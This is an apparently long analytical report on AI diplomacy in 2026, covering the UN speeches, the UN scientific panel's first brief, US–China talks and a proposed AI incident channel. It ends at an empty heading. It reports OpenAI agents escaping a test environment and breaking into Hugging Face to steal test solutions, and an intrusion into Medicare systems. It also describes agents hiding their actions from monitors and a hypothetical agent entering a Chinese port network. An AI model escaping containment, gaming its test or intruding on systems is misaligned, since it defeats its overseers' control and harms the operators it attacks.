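Guterres came closest to repeating Albanese's call. In his farewell address to the Assembly on 22 September, he asked the governments with the most capable AI to set up channels for dialogue. He recalled that Cold War rivals came to recognise "the need to manage shared existential risks", according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026), an AFP report. Albanese had appealed to the interests of humanity, but Guterres's comparison gives Washington and Beijing a self-interested reason to talk, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated largely because each feared for its own survival.

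Guterres also asked for "responsible pacing of AI" and said that killer robots must have no place in the future. The remark about killer robots got more attention. In *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026), Henry Hoffmann, chair of computer science at the University of Chicago, complained that Guterres had turned the issue into a science-fiction film and Trump had turned it into a "nonissue". Hoffmann's criticism fits the headlines but is a little hard on Guterres, whose request for US–China talks was practical.

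### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created both UN bodies in a single resolution, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from all regions, who do not represent their governments. They assess the evidence on AI's benefits and risks, roughly as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. They publish an annual report and shorter briefs, which may inform policy but may not prescribe it.

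The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies and researchers compare their approaches. The resolution scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarise the discussion, but participants do not negotiate a treaty. The resolution excludes military AI from the work of both bodies, so neither can address Guterres's remarks about killer robots.

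Neither body can inspect a laboratory or issue orders, but the United States still came to oppose the panel. In February 2026, 117 countries in the Assembly, including China, voted to appoint the panel's 40 experts. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN.

The United States had been much more supportive of UN work on AI two years earlier. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop their own AI capacity. Both passed without a vote. The two powers can therefore agree on a UN text about AI, at least when it requires very little of them.

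### The panel's first brief

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, the same day as the joint statement. It was still unedited, and the panel released it early so that leaders would have it during the Assembly. Its subject was the Hugging Face break-in. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the finding in the words of Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel. Researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow from three conditions, and over the summer all three had come together outside a laboratory experiment:

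- **A misaligned goal:** OpenAI's agents wanted the solutions to their test badly enough to steal them.
- **The capability to pursue it:** they could break into a well-run company's systems.
- **An environment that allows it:** the test environment had a way out to the internet.

The panel concluded that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can stop the next one. Agents are becoming harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do, and a safeguard that works today may fail once an agent understands it well enough to plan around it. The experts did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. That seems the right way to report a risk that nobody can yet quantify.

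Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, pointed to aviation and medicine as fields that had learned to manage danger through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. She thought AI would need those and more. The panel also suggested that keeping AI safe may no longer be only a job for companies governing themselves, and may be turning into a question of collective security. The Security Council, which is responsible for collective security, was due to discuss AI two days later.

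Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel was too lenient on OpenAI. They say it treated the break-in mainly as a failure of the model's alignment, when it was a failure of corporate oversight. A company that loses control of something dangerous is normally liable for the harm, and they fear that talk of "loss of control" makes misconduct look like a technical problem. They also criticise the panel for doing too much of its work in private. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed such a panel in 2024.

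Tucker and colleagues make a good point about liability. OpenAI chose to make its models less likely to refuse attacks, and it built the test environment that leaked. But the panel did call neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson, and blaming the company doesn't explain why its agents tried to break out. A better-sealed test would have prevented this break-in without changing the agents' tendency to attempt one. National courts, not the UN, can make OpenAI pay damages, so the remedy that Tucker and colleagues prefer depends on governments such as Trump's.

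### What Trump said

Trump spoke less than an hour after Guterres, with Albanese and his foreign minister, Penny Wong, in the audience. The speech lasted about 38 minutes, according to Roll Call's transcript, and less than a tenth of it was about AI. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, found no official White House transcript that day and noticed that press versions differed in places. Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reproduces the AI passage at length.

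Trump said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The joint statement had only called for UN members to explore a new institution, not for the UN to run the technology. Trump's rejection was broad enough to cover that request, but it did not rule out an agreement between Washington and Beijing, whose officials were discussing a communication channel that same week.

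He then announced that American government documents would call AI "super intelligence", saying that "artificial" makes it sound fake. He hoped the rest of the world would follow, adding, "Let's see if I have any power." Borenstein noted that the leaders who spoke after him continued to say "artificial intelligence".

The new name, "superintelligence", could cause confusion because researchers already use it for a future kind of AI that some of them want to prohibit. If an American official uses the same word for a chatbot that answers tax questions, negotiators could interpret "safe superintelligence" very differently. Whoever drafts a US–China text will have to define the term at the start.

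Trump had earlier called concern about AI a hoax. At the UN he implied this again, saying that the people who now warn about AI were the "same group of people" who had invented hoaxes about Russia and Ukraine and had said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein checked the last claim against the UN's 2018 climate report, which warned that the world could pass 1.5°C of warming in about 12 years but did not say that everyone would die. Trump also said the planet had been cooling, but it had warmed by about 0.45°C in the previous 12 years.

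Trump's comparison with climate change would be weak even if he had been right about the climate, because many of the people warning about AI in September 2026 were building it. Altman and Amodei have a great deal of money at stake in its success, so they do not fit the description of activists who oppose progress well.

### The American case against global controls

Behind the insults there is a serious case, and several other governments probably share parts of it in private.

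Trump expects AI to matter more than the Industrial Revolution or the internet. If he is even half right, delaying it would also harm people. If regulation delays AI's discovery of a cancer drug from 2028 to 2030, the drug will come too late for many patients, who will never know that regulation was the reason. This is a strong argument against a long freeze, but a much weaker one against a few weeks of outside testing, which would sacrifice a small part of the benefits and might prevent an accident that turned the public against AI altogether.

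"Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump told the Assembly, in Fox News's wording as quoted by Stan. He also said America was leading by a lot. An AI much better than its rivals could give one country a decisive advantage in war, espionage and trade. Inspectors do not yet have reliable ways to find hidden training runs, so an agreement might bind the United States, where employees talk to journalists and shareholders sue, more tightly than China, a one-party state that can keep a programme secret. Anyone who thinks the Chinese government would use a lead in AI to dominate others has good reason to worry about this imbalance.

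That worry is a reason to insist on verification, however, not to reject global controls altogether, as Trump did. His claim about the size of the lead also weakens his case, because a country that is far ahead, unlike one that is only just ahead, can give up some of its lead to make its models safe. And winning is worthwhile only if the winner can control what it has built, since a model that escaped from its developer would be no less dangerous for being American.

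Trump's third reason was distrust of the UN. *‘Craven Hypocrites!’ Trump Rages at UN Officials in Wild UN Speech* (Griffing, 2026) reports that at the end of the speech he called members of the UN Human Rights Council "craven hypocrites" who had little to say about the persecution of Christians. Countries with very poor human rights records have often sat on that council, so it is reasonable to ask whether a UN body for AI would be any better. Most UN members have no leading AI company, so they would lose little if the technology slowed down, and some would be glad to see American power limited. In 2025 China had also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which did little to reassure Washington that a global body would be neutral.

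The United States has ways to protect itself from a hostile majority. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and the United States can veto any Security Council resolution. It also helped found the IAEA, whose inspectors have served American interests for decades. Trump had been more open to such ideas a year earlier, when he told the Assembly that his government would lead work on an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons, and hoped the UN could play a constructive role. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026), Esther Brimmer, a former American diplomat, thought the United States did not seem ready to abandon the UN even after the 2026 speech.

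Trump's alternative to global rules is American law. He told the Assembly that he would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, and that law enforcement would "rein things in" if necessary. He said he had already used the department on "this very subject" with great success, but did not name the case. The approach has some merit, since breaking into computers and helping someone make a biological weapon are already crimes, and American courts have more power over OpenAI than any UN body is likely to get.

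But prosecutors usually act after the damage is done, and criminal law fits misuse much better than loss of control. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. A prosecutor can look for that intention in a person who uses a model to rob a bank, but in the Hugging Face case no OpenAI employee seems to have intended the attack, so it is unclear whom a prosecutor would charge. Negligence lawsuits might fill part of the gap, as Tucker and colleagues would like, but a judgment comes years later and does little for a hospital in Nairobi that an American model has disabled. Other countries would also be relying on an American president to decide when enforcement was necessary, and Trump had just promised to "encourage" AI, "not rein it in".

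Trump was restating existing policy. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at a Security Council debate in September 2025, so Albanese could not have expected a different answer. The speech showed that pressure from the industry and from more than 20 leaders had not changed the president's public position. In the same month as the speech, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had told senators that Congress had about a year to act.

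### Albanese and Macron respond

When reporters in New York asked Albanese whether the speech had damaged his efforts, he said it had not and that Australia and its partners had "put forward a strong position". He said it was good that AI was on the agenda for the talks between Trump and Xi, and that he would "wait and see" what they produced (AAP, *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip*).

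Albanese's "wait and see" was a sensible response two days before the summit. A public quarrel would have gained Australia nothing, and the agenda in Washington mattered more to his call for cooperation than its reception in New York. The response also described his position honestly. He had signed a statement and given speeches, but the next step was up to Trump and Xi, and he could not compel either of them to act.

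Albanese was more specific that day at a UN meeting on protecting children in the age of AI, which he attended with Macron and the Spanish Prime Minister, Pedro Sánchez. He named three risks: the exploitation of children, AI's potential to enable biological weapons, and the loss of control of AI systems. The joint statement does not mention biological weapons. He said all three risks would increasingly cross borders as AI improved.

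The three dangers need different remedies. Australia can prosecute people who use AI to make images of child abuse and fine platforms that spread them, but its laws can do little about the other two dangers. Starting with children was good politics, since almost no government will defend their exploitation. But it might also lead to an agreement that covers only child safety.

The speech best shows what Albanese meant by a framework. AAP's *Albanese at odds with Trump on calls to slow down AI* (2026) reports that he planned to tell the meeting that countries could build "common standards that protect our children and our communities" and reaffirm "our national sovereignty and our shared humanity". He also planned to present Australia's proposed national standards as an example. Under this framework, each parliament would pass its own laws along agreed lines, without the need for a world authority.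 Trump's attack on globalism barely applies to this approach, although American companies would still have to obey the laws.

Macron also emphasized children and drew the same lesson from social media, that governments had acted too late. "We must act now to protect our children and our young people," he told the Assembly. But he was cautious about what to do, saying that governments need to understand how AI models develop and then build the proper answers. Acting at once can conflict with understanding first, but a duty to report incidents and admit outside evaluators would serve both aims, because governments would learn from it regardless of which rules they later chose.

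### The Security Council meeting

France used its September presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting on 23 September titled "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". French officials thought the Council had not discussed AI's threat to international peace enough, RTL Today reported. The Council had held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, where a co-founder of Anthropic spoke. Nine of the 15 members can put a subject on the agenda, and no country can veto that decision, so the United States could not have prevented the meeting alone. It could, however, veto any resolution that came out of it.

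The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported that Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, were due to brief the members in that order, the last two by video. The Council would hear from both the company whose AI had carried out the summer's best-known break-in and the company that AI had attacked.

Bengio gave the bluntest warning. He told the members that "the dangers are real and imminent" and described a threat that none of them would choose or could contain alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei warned of a risk to humanity at the same meeting.

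Altman talked more about who should decide. He said the most important decisions about AI could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", and that governments accountable to their people had to shape them. He said this would require international cooperation, and that countries that compete and don't always like each other had come together before over a powerful new technology. He did not name the United States and China in that passage, but the description fits them better than any other pair, which makes his call much the same as Albanese's. Unlike Albanese, Altman heads a company that would have to follow whatever governments decided.

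Altman's plea deserves some suspicion. A large company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small competitor, and a chief executive who asks governments to decide can later blame them for deciding badly. He could also have slowed his own company's work without waiting for the Council. Still, because developers are racing each other, asking for rules that bind everyone is consistent with believing the danger is real.

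Reuters described the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to market forces. Washington had already voted against even a panel of scientists, while Beijing had voted for it and prefers to discuss oversight inside the UN. China's support is easy to overrate, because backing a UN process commits Beijing to little while the United States is certain to refuse, and it makes China look like the responsible power. China's willingness to let foreign inspectors into its own data centres would be a better test of its support.

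### What the week produced

The Assembly's general debate is a series of national addresses with no vote at the end, so the leaders' speeches could not by themselves have produced a binding text. The week's main documents on AI were the joint statement, which 22 leaders signed outside any UN procedure, and the panel's unedited brief, which is not binding. The UN had already gained a standing role in AI through the resolution of August 2025 and the appointment of the experts six months later.

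Ian Bremmer, who heads the political risk firm Eurasia Group, told Borenstein that AI could become one of the UN's most meaningful roles, but that the organisation's power is limited. The panel is probably the UN's most useful tool for now. It can give governments such as Kenya's or Australia's an account of an incident that does not come from the company responsible, and it does not need American consent to do so. But it cannot inspect a laboratory that refuses access, and only the US and Chinese governments can compel most of the important laboratories to grant it.

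## The US–China talks and the AI incident channel

Three days after Trump rejected global controls on AI at the UN, the White House announced that he and Xi had agreed on two smaller steps. One was an AI dialogue, in which officials would discuss the technology's risks and benefits. The other was an incident channel, through which either government can warn the other about a serious AI incident. American officials had been exploring both since at least May.

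### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

US and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI risks and global governance. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) described the exchange as "in-depth, professional and constructive". The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch.

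The delegations also wanted different things. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had used earlier talks on climate change. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Diplomats who have come to improve relations have little reason to discuss how to test a model.

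Later that year, in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September summit, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks lapsed when Trump took office, mainly because of how the governments had staffed them, according to Asia Society. One American who had urged Trump's transition team to continue the talks recalled that the new administration did not seem very interested.

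The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributes the change to alarm in Washington and Beijing over Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic. Shortly before Trump flew to Beijing, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication for AI like those it already had in many other areas.

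After Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the agreement to hold talks could end a two-year freeze on direct contact about AI safety. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments. He gave no date or agenda.

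### The exchange in New York

By late July, several sources had told Reuters that the first talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit, with Bessent leading the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, expected little from a first meeting but thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

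In a second Reuters report, which the Indian news site ThePrint carried in early September, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said Chinese officials doubted whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. Their concern was reasonable after the Hugging Face break-in, but it rarely features in American debates, and Washington usually presents China as the less reliable of the two countries.

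The meeting took place in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September, during trade talks between Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. On Sunday night Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Bessent also said officials had resumed where they "left off in Beijing" in May (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*).

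Chinese accounts were vaguer. Sedensky noted that Xinhua said only that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Four days later, the Chinese commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, which had reached their eighth round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

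Attaching AI to the trade talks had the advantage that Bessent and He met often and had their presidents' backing, whereas the Geneva officials had met once and then lost their jobs or their mandate. But finance and trade officials do not run either country's cyber defences. A quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks, and the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months at the summit.

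### What the presidents agreed in Washington

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September and held talks with Trump at the White House on the 24th. He told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but can also cooperate, and that each should develop its strengths instead of guarding against the other. He also said that people must keep control of the technology, which is very close to what Albanese had said in California. Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more, according to the Chinese-language service of Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. This was much warmer than Trump's remarks at the UN two days earlier, although the Chinese summary may have made his reply sound more polished than it was.

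The White House published its account, *Fact Sheet* (2026), shortly before midnight on 25 September. The Chinese side published its list of results the next day, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives it in full. AI is the seventh of the eight items.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
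| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreement on what to call the technology | Yes, "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages, which match almost word for word apart from the names. Officials almost certainly negotiated them together, so neither government can easily deny having agreed to the dialogue or the channel. The passages contain no promise to test models, slow their development or allow laboratory inspections.

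Only the White House claimed that the presidents had also agreed on the term "super intelligence". Trump signed an executive order on 29 September to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term, according to a second White House fact sheet. The Chinese list has "AI" throughout. Xi may have agreed to the term as a courtesy to his host, or the White House may have read too much into a polite remark.

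The difference does no harm as long as both governments treat the two names as synonyms. But if one government took "super intelligence" in the researchers' stricter sense, it could avoid reporting an embarrassing accident through the incident channel by arguing that the system involved was not capable enough to qualify.

The US also limited the dialogue's scope. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote on X that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that Washington had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Albanese had asked for cooperation between the two powers and a discussion of a global framework. Washington accepted some cooperation but refused to discuss a global framework.

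Beijing was more enthusiastic and called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

At the summit, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An intrusion by an AI agent could look like a military cyberattack, in which case the two countries might use both the military line and the AI incident channel at once. Neither government has explained how officials would keep the messages consistent.

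### The round due in November

On 10 November, more than six weeks after the summit, Bessent told a gala of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the dialogue had begun. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the two governments were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents.

Bessent also gave the fullest public account of what Washington wanted to discuss. The agenda included how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Both subjects appear in the joint statement that Albanese signed. The Chinese government's public summary did not list them, so they may have been American proposals that Beijing had yet to accept.

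It has not been publicly confirmed whether the November round took place, who took part or what the result was. As of 17 November neither government had announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). Officials may have missed the date, or they may have met without publicity as part of another meeting, since the September exchange was itself one item in a round of trade talks. The White House's timing was more flexible than Beijing's, because an exchange "by November" could have happened in October.

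### How an incident channel works

For a warning to be useful, someone must first notice an incident and decide that it is serious enough to report. An official must then send a message to a counterpart who is available, understands it and can reach the people able to act on it. Finally, the receiving government must respond, even if only by refraining from retaliation. The United States and China have published very little about any of these steps.

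| Stage | What is public | What is undecided or unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "serious" incident involving a country's own models | What makes an incident serious, and whether near misses count |
| Sender | Either government | Which office, and how it learns of incidents inside companies |
| Receiver | The other government | Which office, and whether someone is always on duty |
| Content | A prompt warning | How much technical detail it has to contain |
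| Follow-up | Nothing | Any duty to reply, share evidence or help |

The trigger is probably the hardest to settle. If the threshold is too low, officials will receive so many messages that they stop reading them carefully, and if it is too high, they won't use the line until there is a disaster. The Medicare intrusion is a good example of a borderline case. OpenAI found no evidence that its prototype had accessed any individual's records, so one government might call it a minor accident, while another might call it a serious breach of a state system.

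Deciding which incidents to report is easier for nuclear accidents than for AI. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which followed the Chernobyl disaster, requires governments to report a release of radioactive material that could affect safety in another country. Instruments can measure such a release, but none gives a comparable reading for an AI agent that has escaped from a test, so American and Chinese officials would have to describe the reportable events in words. They could start with two fairly clear cases, when an agent has entered a network in the other country or when its developer can no longer stop it.

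Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for a warning and no common understanding of how to respond. EconoTimes reported that he feared one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

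### A hypothetical break-in

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased agent, and the agent escapes the test environment and enters the network of a port operator in Ningbo, on China's east coast. The operator's engineers see thousands of rapid actions coming from rented servers in several countries. They shut down part of the system to contain the intruder, which stops the cranes. They cannot tell whose agent it is, just as Hugging Face could not at first.

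Chinese security officials now have to consider the possibility that the US military is preparing to disable the port. Some of them will want to respond in kind. A message from Washington could calm them, but only if Washington knows what happened.

The company therefore has to notice the escape, realise that the target is Chinese and tell the US government before the government can alert China through the incident channel. This reliance on the company is the weakest part of the process. OpenAI was months late in reporting the Medicare intrusion and missed its agents' visits to two federal websites.

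Suppose this company instead reports the escape within six hours. An American official then tells Beijing that the agent belongs to a private company, that nobody ordered it to enter the port and that the company has shut it down. The official also lists the accounts and servers the agent used. Chinese engineers can check some of this immediately. If the activity stopped when the Americans say it did, and the servers match those in the port's logs, the explanation becomes much more believable.

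But they cannot check the intention behind it. A government that had been spying on the port could send the same message as an alibi. The Americans could support their account by handing over the agent's records, including its reasoning, but doing so might reveal how an unreleased model works and which security flaws it can identify.

The reverse case is harder still. If somebody in a third country downloaded an open Chinese model, stripped out its safeguards and used it to attack hospitals in Ohio, Beijing would have nothing to report, because the developer cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy. The channel would be useful here if the United States could use it to ask China for help, perhaps in the form of technical advice on how the model behaves. Bessent has described a channel for warnings, and it is unclear whether it would also carry such requests.

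### The record of a military hotline

Berkowitz noted that some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. That line between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and carried typed messages. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. An AI incident channel would need to carry this kind of message before the other side could misread what it saw.

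The more relevant precedent is the telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries, which the two governments agreed to set up in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, although the link was available and was meant for this sort of incident. The Chinese defence ministry said later that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

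That refusal reflects a long-standing disagreement about what hotlines are for. American officials want one most when relations are bad, while Chinese officials have tended to treat military contact as dependent on good relations. Chinese officials have also worried that a reliable crisis line would make the Americans more willing to take risks near China. In August 2022 Beijing suspended several military talks to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. It agreed to resume them more than a year later.

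An AI incident channel could avoid part of this problem by sending written technical warnings to a duty officer. Receiving one need not be a political gesture, as it is when a defence minister answers the phone, and the sender can deliver the warning even if nobody replies. A standard form and regular tests would help make the messages routine, so that using the channel does not itself signal a crisis. Keeping the channel separate from the trade talks would also help, because either side might otherwise suspend it to make a point about tariffs.

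### American fears: China catching up, and theft

An incident channel is fairly compatible with Trump's fear of letting China catch up, because warning another country about an accident does not require anyone to stop training models. This is probably why he could reject global controls on Tuesday and have a deal with Xi by Friday.

Theft is a more direct obstacle. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing the company's AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used its models for distillation, training a new model on an existing model's answers. Distillation requires no break-in and can be hard to tell from heavy ordinary use. It often breaches the provider's terms of service, but it is a different offence from copying a model's weights.

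These suspicions would affect what Americans were willing to put in a warning. A detailed report on how an agent escaped could reveal some of the agent's abilities to a competitor. An American company might also delay telling its own government if it expected the details to reach Beijing.

A theft could itself be an incident. If criminals stole the weights of a frontier model and removed its safeguards, both countries would be in danger and would benefit from an early warning. But if the Americans suspected a Chinese agency of the theft, warning China would amount to accusing it. The two governments might do better to report the danger over the incident channel and leave the question of guilt to their diplomats.

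### Chinese objections: chips and the wish for equal standing

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese officials have objected ever since, including at the Geneva meeting. To Beijing, a US government that asks for cooperation on safety while withholding advanced chips may simply want to stay ahead.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi made a broader version of this complaint after the September summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he defined fairness between the two countries as rejecting a zero-sum game and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", and asked the United States to treat Chinese companies fairly. He did not mention chips in those remarks, but export controls are an obvious example of what he described.

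The complaint has some merit. But China also has a military use for advanced chips, and a government that fears a rival's army has no duty to equip it. A country with fewer chips will also build fewer dangerous models, whatever the motive for the restriction. Still, the controls give Beijing a reason to distrust every American safety proposal, and Washington has been unwilling to offer to lift them in exchange for anything.

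Stanciuc reported that negotiators kept the subject out of the New York talks on AI. This was sensible if the aim was a quick agreement on warnings, because China can give and receive warnings however many chips it has. Keeping the subject out of talks on limits to AI development will be much harder. Brookings lists export controls, Chinese access to American models, open-source models and the choice of participants among the issues the dialogue has to address.

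Chips had already attracted much attention around the May summit. Fudan University in Shanghai described the debate over whether Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, would travel with Trump. He was missing from the White House's first list of business leaders but boarded the president's plane when it refuelled in Alaska. Observers wondered whether his presence signalled a change in the controls.

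### China's proposals for global governance

China has offered its own plans for AI since October 2023, when Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for equal rights to develop AI regardless of a country's size or political system, and opposed the use of technological monopolies to hold others back. In July 2025, China released a more detailed action plan and proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. China has also courted the UN. Its foreign ministry welcomed the UN's deputy secretary-general, Amina Mohammed, to a dialogue in Xi'an on AI and human development, where the ministry's representative spoke of AI that benefits humanity, according to Fudan University.

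These proposals appeal to countries that have no frontier developers and want access to the technology. They also suit China, which would gain if more countries used its open models and fewer accepted American export controls. China's self-interest does not make the proposals wrong, and a Kenyan official may reasonably care more about getting a useful model than about which government gets credit for it. But the proposals are much more specific about access and development than about what would happen inside a Chinese laboratory training a dangerous model.

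Trump wants America to win, and Xi has promoted global institutions in which the United States has little interest. They could still agree on a bilateral channel because it requires neither a new institution nor a concession on chips. The channel also gives each country the same right to send a warning. Beijing values this reciprocity, which Wang described as a relationship in which "neither side stands above the other".

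### How much the channel is worth

Those who welcomed the channel mostly valued it as a start. Samm Sacks told Reuters before the talks that results would probably be limited, but that a way to share observations and jointly monitor incidents would be an important first step. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought other countries might copy the channel. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the summit's crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

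The sceptics pointed to how little the governments had settled. The summit left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold back even these.

Both groups are largely right because they are judging the channel by different standards. It is a real improvement on the two years of silence before it, and it requires so little that preventing a single mistaken retaliation would make it well worthwhile. But it does very little about the danger Albanese described. A warning goes out after something has gone wrong, so it does not make an agent less likely to escape, and telling Beijing about an uncontrolled model would not bring the model back under control.

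The two governments could make the channel more useful without settling their larger quarrels. They could exchange lists of reportable incidents, name the offices at each end and send a test message every week. Outsiders could most easily judge the channel's value by whether it still worked after the next serious dispute over Taiwan or tariffs.

### Whether Albanese's call played a part

The timing may suggest a link between Albanese's call and the US–China talks. His interview went out on Saturday evening, American time, and Bessent announced his proposal for a notification mechanism the following night. Within a week the United States and China had agreed to cooperate on AI, as Albanese had asked.

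Albanese's call is very unlikely to have led to the talks, because they were already planned when he spoke. Trump and Xi had agreed on a dialogue in May, four months before his call and two months before the Hugging Face break-in. In July, Reuters reported that talks were planned for September, and Bessent was already meeting the Chinese delegation that weekend. The idea of an emergency line also predated the May summit.

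The published results of the Washington summit do not mention Australia or the joint statement. Albanese may have raised the subject privately with American officials, but there is no public evidence that he changed the timing or content of the agreement. Anyone who had followed the news since July could have known that AI talks were coming, and Albanese would have had better information than the public. He was most likely voicing support for a negotiation he knew was under way.

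## The APEC summit in Shenzhen

Albanese, Trump and Xi attended the annual APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, in southern China, on 18 and 19 November 2026. Of the three, Xi came closest to repeating the appeal Albanese had made two months earlier for the United States and China to cooperate on AI risks. Albanese talked mostly about sharing the economic benefits of AI. Trump again rejected regulation but said that he and Xi wanted to work on safety rules.

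| Leader | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Albanese | The United States and China should cooperate in the interests of humanity | APEC economies should share the benefits of AI and face its risks together |
| Trump | No "globalist scheme" to control AI, but a dialogue and an incident channel with China | No "robust regulation", but reasonable safety rules with Xi |
| Xi | People must keep control of AI, and the two countries can cooperate | The two countries should coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

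### Trump at the summit and on television

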